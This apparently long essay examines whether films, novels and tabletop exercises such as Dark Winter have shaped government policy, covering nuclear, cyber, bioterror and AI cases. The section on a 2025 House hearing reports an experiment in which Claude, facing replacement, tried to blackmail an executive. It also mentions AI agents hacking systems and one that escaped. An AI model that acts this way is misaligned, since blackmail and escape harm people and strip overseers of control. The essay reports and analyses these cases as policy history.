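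| *Slaughterbots* | Diplomats in Geneva, November 2017 | Non-binding principles, 2019 | None that anyone has shown |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | Joe Biden, 2023 | An executive order on AI | At most, added to his worries |
| A clip from *The Matrix* | A House committee, June 2025 | The announcement of an AGI safety bill | Illustrated the case for the bill |

### Reagan and *The Day After*

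*The Day After* is a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors around Lawrence, Kansas, get radiation sickness. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. President Reagan had seen it six weeks earlier at Camp David, over his chief of staff's objections, according to Craig (2023). In his diary entry for 10 October (Reagan, 1983), he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

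Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". In January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. But Gizmodo concludes from the same diary that Reagan thought the film supported his existing tough policy.

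Reagan's diary contains some evidence for both readings. On 10 October, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. On 18 November, he dismissed the film as anti-nuclear propaganda. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was due to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast, and Reagan wanted him to use the film to defend what the government was already doing. But in the same entry, Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that someone should tell them America was not planning one.

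Reagan also held the views behind the later treaty before the film. In 1981, he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own, which is close to what the two sides agreed in 1987. In April 1982, he said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The film didn't stop him from sending the new missiles to West Germany in the week of the broadcast.

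Reagan had reasons besides *The Day After* to be frightened in the autumn of 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and his commanders briefed him on the plans for a nuclear war. He wrote in his memoirs that the events described in the briefing resembled those in the film, so the film may have helped him picture what the briefing meant. The 1987 INF Treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign it, and Gorbachev didn't take power until 1985.

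A telegram popularly cited as evidence of the influence of *The Day After* never existed. Reagan was said to have sent it to the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, after a summit with Gorbachev, crediting the film with a part in the result. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983, on the weekend it opened. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan put down his notes during a meeting on nuclear arms the following Wednesday and retold the plot to officials and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported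 a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

In September 1984, after 15 more months of work, Reagan signed a directive known as NSDD-145. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting the government's computers.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into computers shared over telephone lines, and the Pentagon set up a computer security centre in 1981. The screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted Ware, so his warning reached the president through the film, 16 years after he gave it. Officials might eventually have written a similar directive without the film. But Kaplan's account identifies who asked for the review, when, and why, and no such account exists for *The Day After*.

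Reagan's question didn't determine the directive's contents. The NSA had its own interest in gaining authority over other agencies' computers, and many in Congress thought the directive gave too much power to a spy agency. This was the main political dispute about the policy, and the film didn't address it. In 1987, Congress assigned responsibility for most unclassified government systems to a civilian standards bureau.

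Legislators used *WarGames* too. In September 1983, Representative Dan Glickman opened a House hearing on computer security by playing about four minutes of it. The House report on the 1984 computer crime law described the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. This is rare written evidence that legislators had a particular story in mind. But members of Congress had been proposing computer crime laws since 1977. In the summer of 1983, the FBI had also caught young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and one of them testified at Glickman's hearing. The film probably provided an easy way to explain the break-ins, which in turn made it hard to dismiss.

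### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a man who releases an engineered virus in New York. Bill Clinton read it early in 1998. The novel alarmed him enough that he asked intelligence experts how realistic it was, The New York Times reported that April. On 10 April, he met a group of outside scientists at the White House, including the geneticists Joshua Lederberg and Craig Venter. On 22 May, he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines for use after a biological attack. He then asked Congress for about $300 million for biodefence, and Congress provided $51 million to start the stockpile.

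Like Reagan, Clinton asked whether the story could come true. But biodefence already had much more support in Washington in 1998 than computer security had in 1983. A Japanese cult had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Clinton had signed a directive on terrorism that summer, and a 1996 law paid for training emergency services in American cities. In December 1997 the Pentagon announced it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. In March 1998 officials ran an exercise about an engineered virus, and it went badly.

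The novel therefore probably drew Clinton's attention to biodefence and sped up the government's response. White House staff had already wanted more money for biodefence. Clinton now asked them about it, and he announced the stockpile within months of reading the book. Preston had interviewed government biodefence experts for the novel, so some of what alarmed Clinton came from people who worked for him. A president who reads such a novel may take it as independent confirmation of his advisers' warnings when it is repeating them.

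### Two weaker cases about AI

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a roughly seven-minute film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the film, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and fires a small explosive charge into their head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

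The film *Slaughterbots* can't have caused the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing the subject there since 2014 and had agreed in December 2016 to set up the group that was meeting in November 2017, when the film was released. In 2019, they adopted 11 nonbinding principles. The film reached millions of people online, but diplomats in Geneva follow instructions from their governments, and the countries most interested in building autonomous weapons had strategic reasons to oppose a ban.

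Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, criticised *Slaughterbots* in *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce drones like those in the film to kill civilians, and that people would find defences against them. Russell and several colleagues published a reply. Specialists who advise governments can reject a whole film because of one weak assumption, which is a serious problem when they are the intended audience.

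The claim that a film influenced President Biden's AI policy rests on one remark by Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In 2023, the two watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine into destroying itself. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The AP published the story when Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, and many people have since cited the film as the origin of the order.

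The dates make it unlikely that the film prompted the executive order. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May and AI experts in June, before the film opened in the United States on 12 July. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, a requirement that resembles the July commitments much more than anything in the film. Reed's remark, like Vance's about AI 2027, is good evidence that a leader watched or read a story, but Reed himself implied that Biden was worried about AI before he saw the film.

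### *The Matrix* at a House hearing

On 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played the committee a film clip that he said was from *The Matrix*. According to the transcript in the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he described the clip as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He had already shown a picture of a paralysed woman who could speak again with the help of AI, a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained that the supposed *Matrix* clip was not from that film.

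Krishnamoorthi then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would seek to "surveil and suppress us", and that "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". The clip doesn't support this conclusion very well. No government controls the machines in the *Matrix* films, so it wouldn't matter which country had built them. Krishnamoorthi did return to the danger of uncontrolled machines a moment later, when he said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. He added that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to humans.

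No other member or witness mentioned the film. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a witness, did mention another detail from Krishnamoorthi's speech, a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Members also asked about recent experiments by Anthropic. In one, researchers gave Claude a job at an invented company and access to emails. The emails implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and in some runs Claude tried to blackmail him. Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said no, because companies publish such research, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

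Researchers also made up the characters and plot of the blackmail experiment, but the AI's actions in it came from a real system. A witness from the company could explain how the test worked and admit that it was extreme. A member of Congress can learn something about existing AI from the experiment, whereas the film clip could only show what its makers had imagined.

Nobody at the hearing mentioned AI 2027, which had come out less than three months earlier. The year 2027 came up only in Clark's forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive and how much electricity it would need. Some exchanges still resembled the scenario's plot. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research and development. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if that AI occasionally tried blackmail, and Beall said that the danger starts when an AI can build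 its successors. Anthropic's staff had been thinking about automated research for years, so these answers need not have come from AI 2027.

Members also responded to their fear in different ways. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then concluded that America had to win and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow it down. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a superintelligence. Transformer welcomed the hearing but noted that Congress had seemed to wake up to AGI before, in spring 2023, and that in the week of the hearing it appeared ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop that plan.

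### What became of the AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a different bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, on the day of the hearing. MeriTalk reported that it would stop federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries, with limited exceptions. The committee had already investigated one such company, DeepSeek. The AGI Safety Act had only been announced. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Krishnamoorthi hadn't introduced it yet and offered readers ways to support it.

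There is no sign that he has introduced it since. He lost the Democratic primary for the Senate in March 2026, as PBS reported in *Illinois Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton wins Democratic primary for U.S. Senate* (2026). His House term ends in January 2027.

The clip probably didn't give him the idea for the bill either. He was already working on the bill when he chose the clip, and two weeks earlier he had joined Moolenaar and others in proposing that the NSA write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). As Mowshowitz pointed out, nobody knows how to ensure that AGI is aligned with human values, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to comply with the bill. By contrast, *WarGames* had shown a specific weakness, a computer that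 anyone could reach by telephone, and Vessey needed only a week to find out whether it was real.

In July 2026, Moran, who had earlier asked about automated research, joined Ted Lieu in introducing a bill with a much more specific requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act, described by Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would make Lieu's shutdown switch mandatory for the most powerful systems and let the secretary of homeland security order developers to use it. This would settle who has the authority to shut a system down, a problem the middle managers in Gwern's 2022 story fail to solve.

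Lieu and Moran, the sponsors of the House AI kill switch bill, cited real events rather than fiction. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Lieu's office, connects the bill to the hack by OpenAI's agents. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* reports that Lieu also cited two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities had led the Commerce Department to restrict access to them. The bill would require companies to report certain incidents and keep the records that investigators need, including a copy of the model. Beall, whose organisation supports the bill, had told the 2025 hearing that the government should test AI systems for the risk of losing control of them, but Moran and Lieu introduced the bill only after a real system had got out.

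## Dark Winter and later pandemic exercises

Tabletop exercises require their players to make decisions, which films don't. In June 2001, former senior American officials took part in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in which they failed to contain a simulated smallpox attack. Its organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney that September, and they have since received credit for a government order of new vaccine within the week. The government did speed up its vaccine purchases that autumn, but it had signed the contract the year before the exercise, and the attacks of September 11 had changed what officials feared. Four more exercises between 2005 and 2019 warned of epidemics that would overwhelm governments, but there is little sign that officials did much about these warnings before COVID-19.

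### Three meetings about smallpox

John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary who ran a Washington think tank, proposed the exercise. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page *Dark Winter* lists four main designers: Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, who studied biodefence at Johns Hopkins University, and Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research institute. O'Toole had already published a similar scenario in *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), which described an attack on a city during a visit by the vice president. She hoped to make readers of an infectious disease journal think about how they would respond. With Dark Winter, the designers meant to shock influential people in Washington, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school.

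The players sat on a stage at Andrews Air Force Base while some 60 observers watched. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played their former roles as heads of the CIA and the FBI, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists, from organisations including the BBC and the New York Times, questioned Nunn at a mock press conference.

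The script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) sets the first meeting on 9 December 2002, when the president and his advisers gather to discuss Iraqi troops on the border with Kuwait. Before they can start, the national security adviser shows them a local television report in which a reporter outside an Oklahoma City hospital says that doctors suspect smallpox. In a later clip, one of five prepared for the exercise, an expert tells a cable news channel that the country doesn't have enough vaccine and faces "a very dark winter in America".

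In the scenario, terrorists have infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia. At first, the players know of only 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma and 30 suspected ones in three states. They also know that smallpox kills about 30 percent of its victims, that vaccination works within a few days of exposure, and that the United States has 12 million doses for 280 million people. Keating wants to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours. The players instead choose to vaccinate people who have been in contact with patients, along with health and safety workers in the affected states, and to keep some doses for the armed forces.

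By the second meeting, set on 15 December, there are 2,000 cases in 15 states, and only 1.25 million doses remain. The players' own policy accounts for little of the vaccine used. The briefing explains that political pressure grew as cases rose, so the first three states received a million doses each and twelve others half a million each. Those 9 million doses and the 1.75 million for the armed forces make up all the vaccine used. Two people have died in a riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, the secretary of state is in hospital, and a fictional governor of Texas has closed the border with Oklahoma.

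At the third meeting, on 22 December, the players learn of 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine itself. No vaccine is left, and the factories need at least four more weeks. A chart then projects 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February, numbers described in the script as "highly speculative". CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), which summarises the designers' article about the exercise, adds that health advisers told the players they expected to contain the epidemic. The 3 million figure was the worst case, with no new vaccine and no systematic effort to contain the disease. Later accounts often give it without these conditions.

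The exercise ended with anonymous letters demanding that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi defector had blamed Iraq, and the players' briefers considered the claim highly credible but had no forensic evidence for it.

Some of what the players learned didn't depend on the designers' plot. John White, a former deputy defence secretary, said he had been tentative for most of the exercise because he knew so little about epidemics. Some players wanted to seal off whole regions before they understood what this would involve. Keating refused to let Washington turn states into "leper colonies", which showed that governors and presidents could disagree about who was in charge.

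### Ten new infections or three

The projection of 3 million cases depended mainly on the assumption that each patient infects 10 other people. The table shows what happens to the same 3,000 first cases at lower rates:

| New infections per case | First round of spread | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 6.9 (a high later estimate, with no control measures) | 20,700 | 143,000 | 986,000 |
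| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 (the median in 51 real outbreaks) | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

After two rounds of spread, the total, including the first 3,000 cases, is 333,000 if each patient infects 10 others but 39,000 if each infects 3. The vaccine shortage, the exercise's main lesson, also depends on this infection rate. The script assumes that each patient has about 100 contacts, so vaccinating all of them through two rounds would take 33 million doses at the higher rate, nearly three times the national supply, but only 3.9 million at the lower one. The government would then have had enough vaccine for the policy the players chose, though frightened people might still have demanded the rest, as they do in the story.

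The designers took their transmission rate from European smallpox outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. Barrett, a critic of the exercise, traces its key assumptions to one of these, the Yugoslav epidemic of 1972, in which doctors at first didn't recognise the disease. The designers also expected late diagnosis and assumed that only about 20 percent of Americans were still immune. In a passage that Mitigation Journal (2006) reproduces, they argued that a lower rate would be "unreasonably optimistic" and therefore irresponsible.

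Later reviews of the evidence mostly favour the critics. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first case infected a median of 2 people, and in about half of the outbreaks it infected one or none. However, the highest number was 38, and the median was 12 in outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals. The median was 5 when doctors missed the first case and 1 when they identified it.

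These figures can't simply replace the designers' 10. Many people in the affected countries had some immunity from childhood vaccination, and health officials were already isolating patients. The median also fails to capture rare patients who infect dozens. If nine patients infect one person each and a tenth infects 31, the median is 1 but the average is 4. The average matters more in an attack that starts with 3,000 cases.

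*Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) reviewed estimates of how many people each smallpox case would infect, on average, if nobody were immune and nobody tried to stop the spread. Most were between 3.5 and 6.9, and the uncertainty range for the highest of these reached just above 10. Dark Winter's rate was therefore at the edge of what was plausible for an epidemic with no response.

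An assumption of 10 new infections per patient is much harder to defend in the later rounds, after everyone knows about the attack. Nishiura and colleagues cite an estimate that patients cause only about 24 percent of infections before their rash appears. Isolating every patient by then would cut the 10 new infections to 2.4. Isolation would be imperfect in practice, but J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American, in *Uncertain Threat*, that it was "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. He said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, and that by the time they were contagious they usually felt too ill to leave their beds.

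Within months of the exercise, the CDC's own modellers used a lower number, 3 infections per case, in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001). Fox News quoted CDC researchers as saying that nobody could reliably demonstrate an average above 2. The researchers pointed to the last natural case, in 1977, when 12 unvaccinated people had face-to-face contact with the patient and none became ill.

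The players' briefing also gave an example of the opposite, a German hospital where one patient who never left his room infected 30 people. Scientific American gives the number as 19 in what is probably the same outbreak, in Meschede in 1970, and explains that the patient had a cough, which is unusual in smallpox and made him far more contagious. Still, nobody can rule out a faster epidemic today. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* points out that many modern buildings, including hospitals, recirculate their air, and that the speed of spread in a developed country is unknown.

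A severe assumption is reasonable for testing whether a stockpile is big enough, because unused vaccine harms nobody, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to vaccinate healthy people before an attack, because the vaccine sometimes causes serious illness. For that decision, officials needed a realistic estimate of the danger and a way to compare policies. The government later asked three groups of modellers to work on common scenarios. According to McKenzie (2004), in *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, their early results agreed that finding patients promptly and vaccinating their contacts should work. McKenzie also warned against relying on any model's exact numbers and advised policymakers to compare the outcomes of different strategies.

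### The vice president's briefing and the vaccine order

Dark Winter had little visible effect during its first summer. On 23 July 2001, Nunn told a House hearing that the exercise had been only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". According to Pitt Med, relatively few people heard about the exercise, and most of those who did weren't terribly alarmed. It did interest some legislators. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that October, Senator Mary Landrieu said that she and a colleague had decided before September 11 to hold the hearing (*The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism*, 2002).

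After the September 11 attacks, Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing. Larsen came to the White House with a tube of harmless white powder in his jacket. The powder was chemically almost identical to weaponized anthrax, but no security officer asked him about it, which demonstrated the danger better than anything in the script.

Pitt Med reports that after O'Toole and others briefed Cheney that month, the government ordered new vaccine within the week. The magazine had reason to favor them, since the University of Pittsburgh had just hired O'Toole, Inglesby and their entire staff. But an earlier news report, NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* (7 October 2001), states that the Clinton administration had already signed a contract in 2000 for 40 million doses, for delivery in 2004, and that the Bush administration had moved the delivery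 date to 2002 in the week before the report. The Dark Winter players had seen the contract on one of their briefing slides.

The briefing may therefore have helped to speed up an existing order. It may also have helped to enlarge it. By March 2002, the manufacturer Acambis was under contract for 209 million doses, according to CIDRAP News. Nunn told the October hearing that the health department's steps on vaccine were "probably an outgrowth of this kind of discussion". His guess is reasonable because he knew the people involved, but he had also had a leading role in the exercise.

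The September 11 attacks are the more obvious explanation for the government's hurry. The organisers had almost three months before the attacks to persuade the administration, but the delivery date changed only afterwards, within four weeks. The anthrax letters probably mattered less to that first decision. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* puts the arrival of the first known letter, in Florida, three weeks after September 11, so the news was only just breaking when the government changed the date. The letters could easily have contributed to the larger order that followed.

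Dark Winter is more useful for explaining why the government gave smallpox such priority. The September attackers used aircraft, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so neither attack pointed to smallpox in particular. Senior officials had the exercise in mind. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to it several times, and the notes to Chapter 26 of his memoirs cite it. But intelligence officials had worried for years about smallpox from the old Soviet weapons programme, and the 2000 contract shows that the previous administration took the danger seriously before Dark Winter.

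### The campaign to vaccinate millions

At the October hearing, Senator Pat Roberts asked whether the country should prepare to vaccinate everyone. O'Toole said she would not recommend it "in the absence of a clear threat". She wanted a stockpile, but thought the country had more urgent uses for its money than vaccinating people in advance. The exercise's briefing had put the risk of a serious, possibly lethal, reaction at up to 1 in 5,000, or up to 2,000 reactions among 10 million people.

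In December 2002, President George W. Bush nevertheless announced a programme to vaccinate civilians before any attack. The first phase would offer vaccine to 500,000 health workers, and the second to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers. After that, members of the public who insisted could have it. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had taken part, less than 8 percent of the first target. This was close to the number Lane had recommended, but it was the result of too few people volunteering.

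The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, by a committee that advised the CDC, blames the lack of a public explanation. Nobody told state health officials why smallpox was the main concern, why vaccination was urgent, or how the government had arrived at its targets. The president said he had no information that an attack was imminent. The committee also found that someone, presumably at the top of the executive branch, had severely limited the CDC's ability to speak with authority about the programme.

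In June 2002, the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines recommended vaccinating at most 20,000 people against smallpox. In October, after newspapers had reported that the White House was considering 500,000, the experts adopted the same number. Their chairman called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on about 5,100 hospitals each vaccinating 100 people. The change made sense because smallpox patients would go to the nearest emergency room, not to a special hospital. But the coincidence made some people suspect political pressure, and nobody gave a public health reason for offering the vaccine to everyone else.

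Hospitals had to weigh a known risk from the vaccine against an unknown risk of attack. The head of one large hospital system told the committee that he didn't think the evidence justified vaccinating even a core group of 100 staff, and wondered whether the government knew something it wasn't sharing. Another system decided to plan for vaccination but not to start unless a case appeared somewhere in the world. In the spring of 2003, reports of heart problems after vaccination gave volunteers another reason to decline.

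The programme also took staff and money from other health work. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies said their smallpox work had harmed their preparations for other kinds of bioterrorism. One county was fighting a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time, and others delayed childhood vaccinations, cancelled family planning clinics or cut services for mothers and children.

The approaching war with Iraq probably explains the vaccination programme better than Dark Winter, which was held 18 months earlier. The administration was telling the public that Iraq had biological weapons, and the Institute of Medicine lists the coming war among the few facts available to hospitals. Dark Winter could have made this threat easier to imagine, because its plot had also linked Iraq with smallpox. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no smallpox weapons, which removed the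 most pressing argument for vaccination.

If officials did get the idea of mass vaccination from Dark Winter, they drew a conclusion its lead designer had publicly rejected. Like the exercises based on AI 2027, Dark Winter started from an assumed crisis and couldn't show how likely one was. Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist quoted by NNBW, thought terrorists would prefer conventional bombs because spreading a disease effectively is difficult. O'Toole herself had written in 1999 that only terrorists backed by a rogue state could get the smallpox virus.

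### Four more warnings before COVID-19

The same group of specialists continued to stage exercises, and the federal government ran a very large one of its own:

| Exercise | Date | Imagined epidemic | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Storm | January 2005 | Smallpox attacks on European and American cities | Countries would keep their vaccine for themselves |
| Clade X | May 2018 | An engineered virus kills 150 million people | Nobody could make a new vaccine fast enough |
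| Crimson Contagion | January to August 2019 | Influenza from China kills 586,000 Americans | Agencies wouldn't know who was in charge, and supplies would run out |
| Event 201 | October 2019 | A coronavirus kills 65 million people | Governments and companies had no joint plan for trade, travel or false information |

In Atlantic Storm, Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, played an American president meeting other leaders as smallpox broke out. The UPMC Center for Biosecurity in Pittsburgh, where the designers had moved, lists Inglesby and Larsen among the organisers, who chose a much lower rate of spread than in Dark Winter. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that each of the first patients infected three others. Mitigation Journal adds that each patient in the next round infected an average of 0.25. At those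 rates, 3,000 first cases would lead to 9,000 in the next round and 2,250 in the one after, so the epidemic would already be shrinking. The organisers could still show leaders quarrelling over vaccine, which suggests that Dark Winter hadn't needed such an extreme number to make its political points.

The vaccine shortage in Atlantic Storm was real, except in countries that had bought vaccine after 2001. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that producing enough to slow a global epidemic could take ten years. Four months after the exercise, WHO's members adopted stronger rules on reporting outbreaks, which they had been negotiating since the SARS epidemic of 2003. Atlantic Storm was therefore at most a small part of the reason they adopted them.

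Clade X took place in Washington in May 2018. O'Toole played the secretary of homeland security, and Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in Dark Winter. The organisers asked the government to develop the ability to produce vaccines against new diseases within months. That same month, the White House broke up its separate office for global health security and moved most of the staff to other teams. In September it published a national biodefence strategy, which Congress had already ordered in 2016. The messenger RNA technology behind some of the first COVID-19 vaccines was ready in time, partly because of military research funding that began about five years before Clade X.

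Crimson Contagion had the best chance of changing policy, because the federal health department ran it and many of the people who would handle a real pandemic took part. They came from 19 federal agencies, 12 states and dozens of local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus back from China, and the first American patient lives in Chicago. The players argued about which agency was in charge, states couldn't get clear answers about masks and ventilators, and cities disagreed about closing schools. A draft report from that October described these problems and a lack of money and of American factories for medical supplies.

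The New York Times published the draft on 19 March 2020, when hospitals were running short of masks. President Donald Trump said that day that nobody had known a pandemic of this size would come. The White House cited one action it had taken after the exercise, a September 2019 executive order to improve influenza vaccines. The order did not cover masks. Officials had said in early March that the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic.

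Officials had only a few months to act on Crimson Contagion, so they couldn't reasonably have been expected to build new factories. But they could have settled the argument over who was in charge, which would have cost much less, and it broke out again in 2020. The vaccine shortage in Dark Winter was easier to fix because the government could buy one product from a company already under contract. Officials were also frightened after September 11 and had money to spend, and nothing comparable happened in 2019.

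### Event 201 and the conspiracy theories

Johns Hopkins held Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The 15 players included the head of China's disease control agency and executives from an airline, a hotel chain and a drug company. In the scenario, a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months. As in Dark Winter, the organisers used realistic news clips, and put the recordings online.

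Chinese doctors noticed the first COVID-19 patients about two months later. By late January 2020, people on social media were claiming that the organisers had predicted the pandemic, or planned it. The Johns Hopkins centre replied on 24 January that Event 201 had not been a prediction, and that the centre was not forecasting 65 million deaths from the new virus. That summer, a film in the *Plandemic* series still presented the exercise as evidence of a plot. In a 2021 book, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, treated Dark Winter and its successors as rehearsals for taking away people's freedom.

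The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks, because coronaviruses had already caused SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, and any specialist choosing a likely pandemic would have considered one. Public health groups also held exercises so often that a real pandemic was likely to begin soon after one of them. Most of the details of Event 201 were wrong, including the country of origin, the role of pigs and the number of deaths. WHO later estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

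Event 201's organisers expected false information to spread in a pandemic and recommended that governments and media companies work together against it. People who already suspected a plot saw this advice as a plan for censorship. Realistic staged news reports help hold officials' attention, but they can later mislead people who see them online and do not know they were staged.

The Johns Hopkins centre now opens its page on Dark Winter with a notice that both the scenario and the inputs its experts used to model the epidemic were fictional. The notice may protect the centre from some accusations, but "fictional" is a strange description of the exercise's most disputed number, which the designers had defended as an estimate from real outbreaks.

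## Experiments that compare stories with statistics

Experiments give little reason to think that stories persuade officials better than facts do. In the largest experiment about AI, stories got the attention of American state legislators about as well as expert information did. In an experiment on childcare, a story seemed to weaken some legislators' support for the policies it promoted. Because experimenters decide at random who receives a story and who receives something else, they can separate the story's effect from everything else happening at the time, which nobody can do with Dark Winter or AI 2027.

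Researchers call a story about particular people or events "narrative evidence" and usually compare it with statistics or other general facts. Their results depend heavily on what they measure afterwards. Noticing a message, believing it, supporting a policy and voting for that policy are separate steps, and an official can take one without taking the next.

| Outcome | Typical measure | Have researchers tested stories on officials? |
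|---|---|---|
| Attention | Clicking a link, attending a briefing, remembering a message | Yes, in the United States, Canada and Chile |
| Belief | Rating a public service, estimating a risk | Yes for a hospital, but not for AI risk |
| Policy support | Rating a proposal from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" | Yes, for childcare |
| Decision | Sponsoring a bill or voting for it | Only expert briefings, not stories |

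### Emails about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Each type of email came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34 percent.

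Offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more often than control offices, and those that received a story engaged 34 percent more often. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two approaches were equally effective, and a rough calculation supports them. If each approach went to about 2,430 offices and 10 percent of control offices engaged, 311 offices would have engaged after receiving expert information and 326 after receiving a story. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 20 offices between groups of this size, so a gap of 15 is no reason to prefer stories.

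*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), written for a wider audience, called the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information. But their experiment measured whether someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. A reader who clicks because the story seems absurd counts the same as one who is convinced, and in many offices the reader may be an assistant. The control email also offered no material about AI, so some of the increase may have come from having something on the subject to click on.

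State legislators in the experiment paid as much attention to ethics as to competition, whichever party they belonged to. This challenges the idea that officials see AI mainly as a race with China. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage. Still, a wrongful arrest is a much more familiar kind of problem than an AI takeover, so the results may not apply to takeover scenarios.

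### Whose story it is

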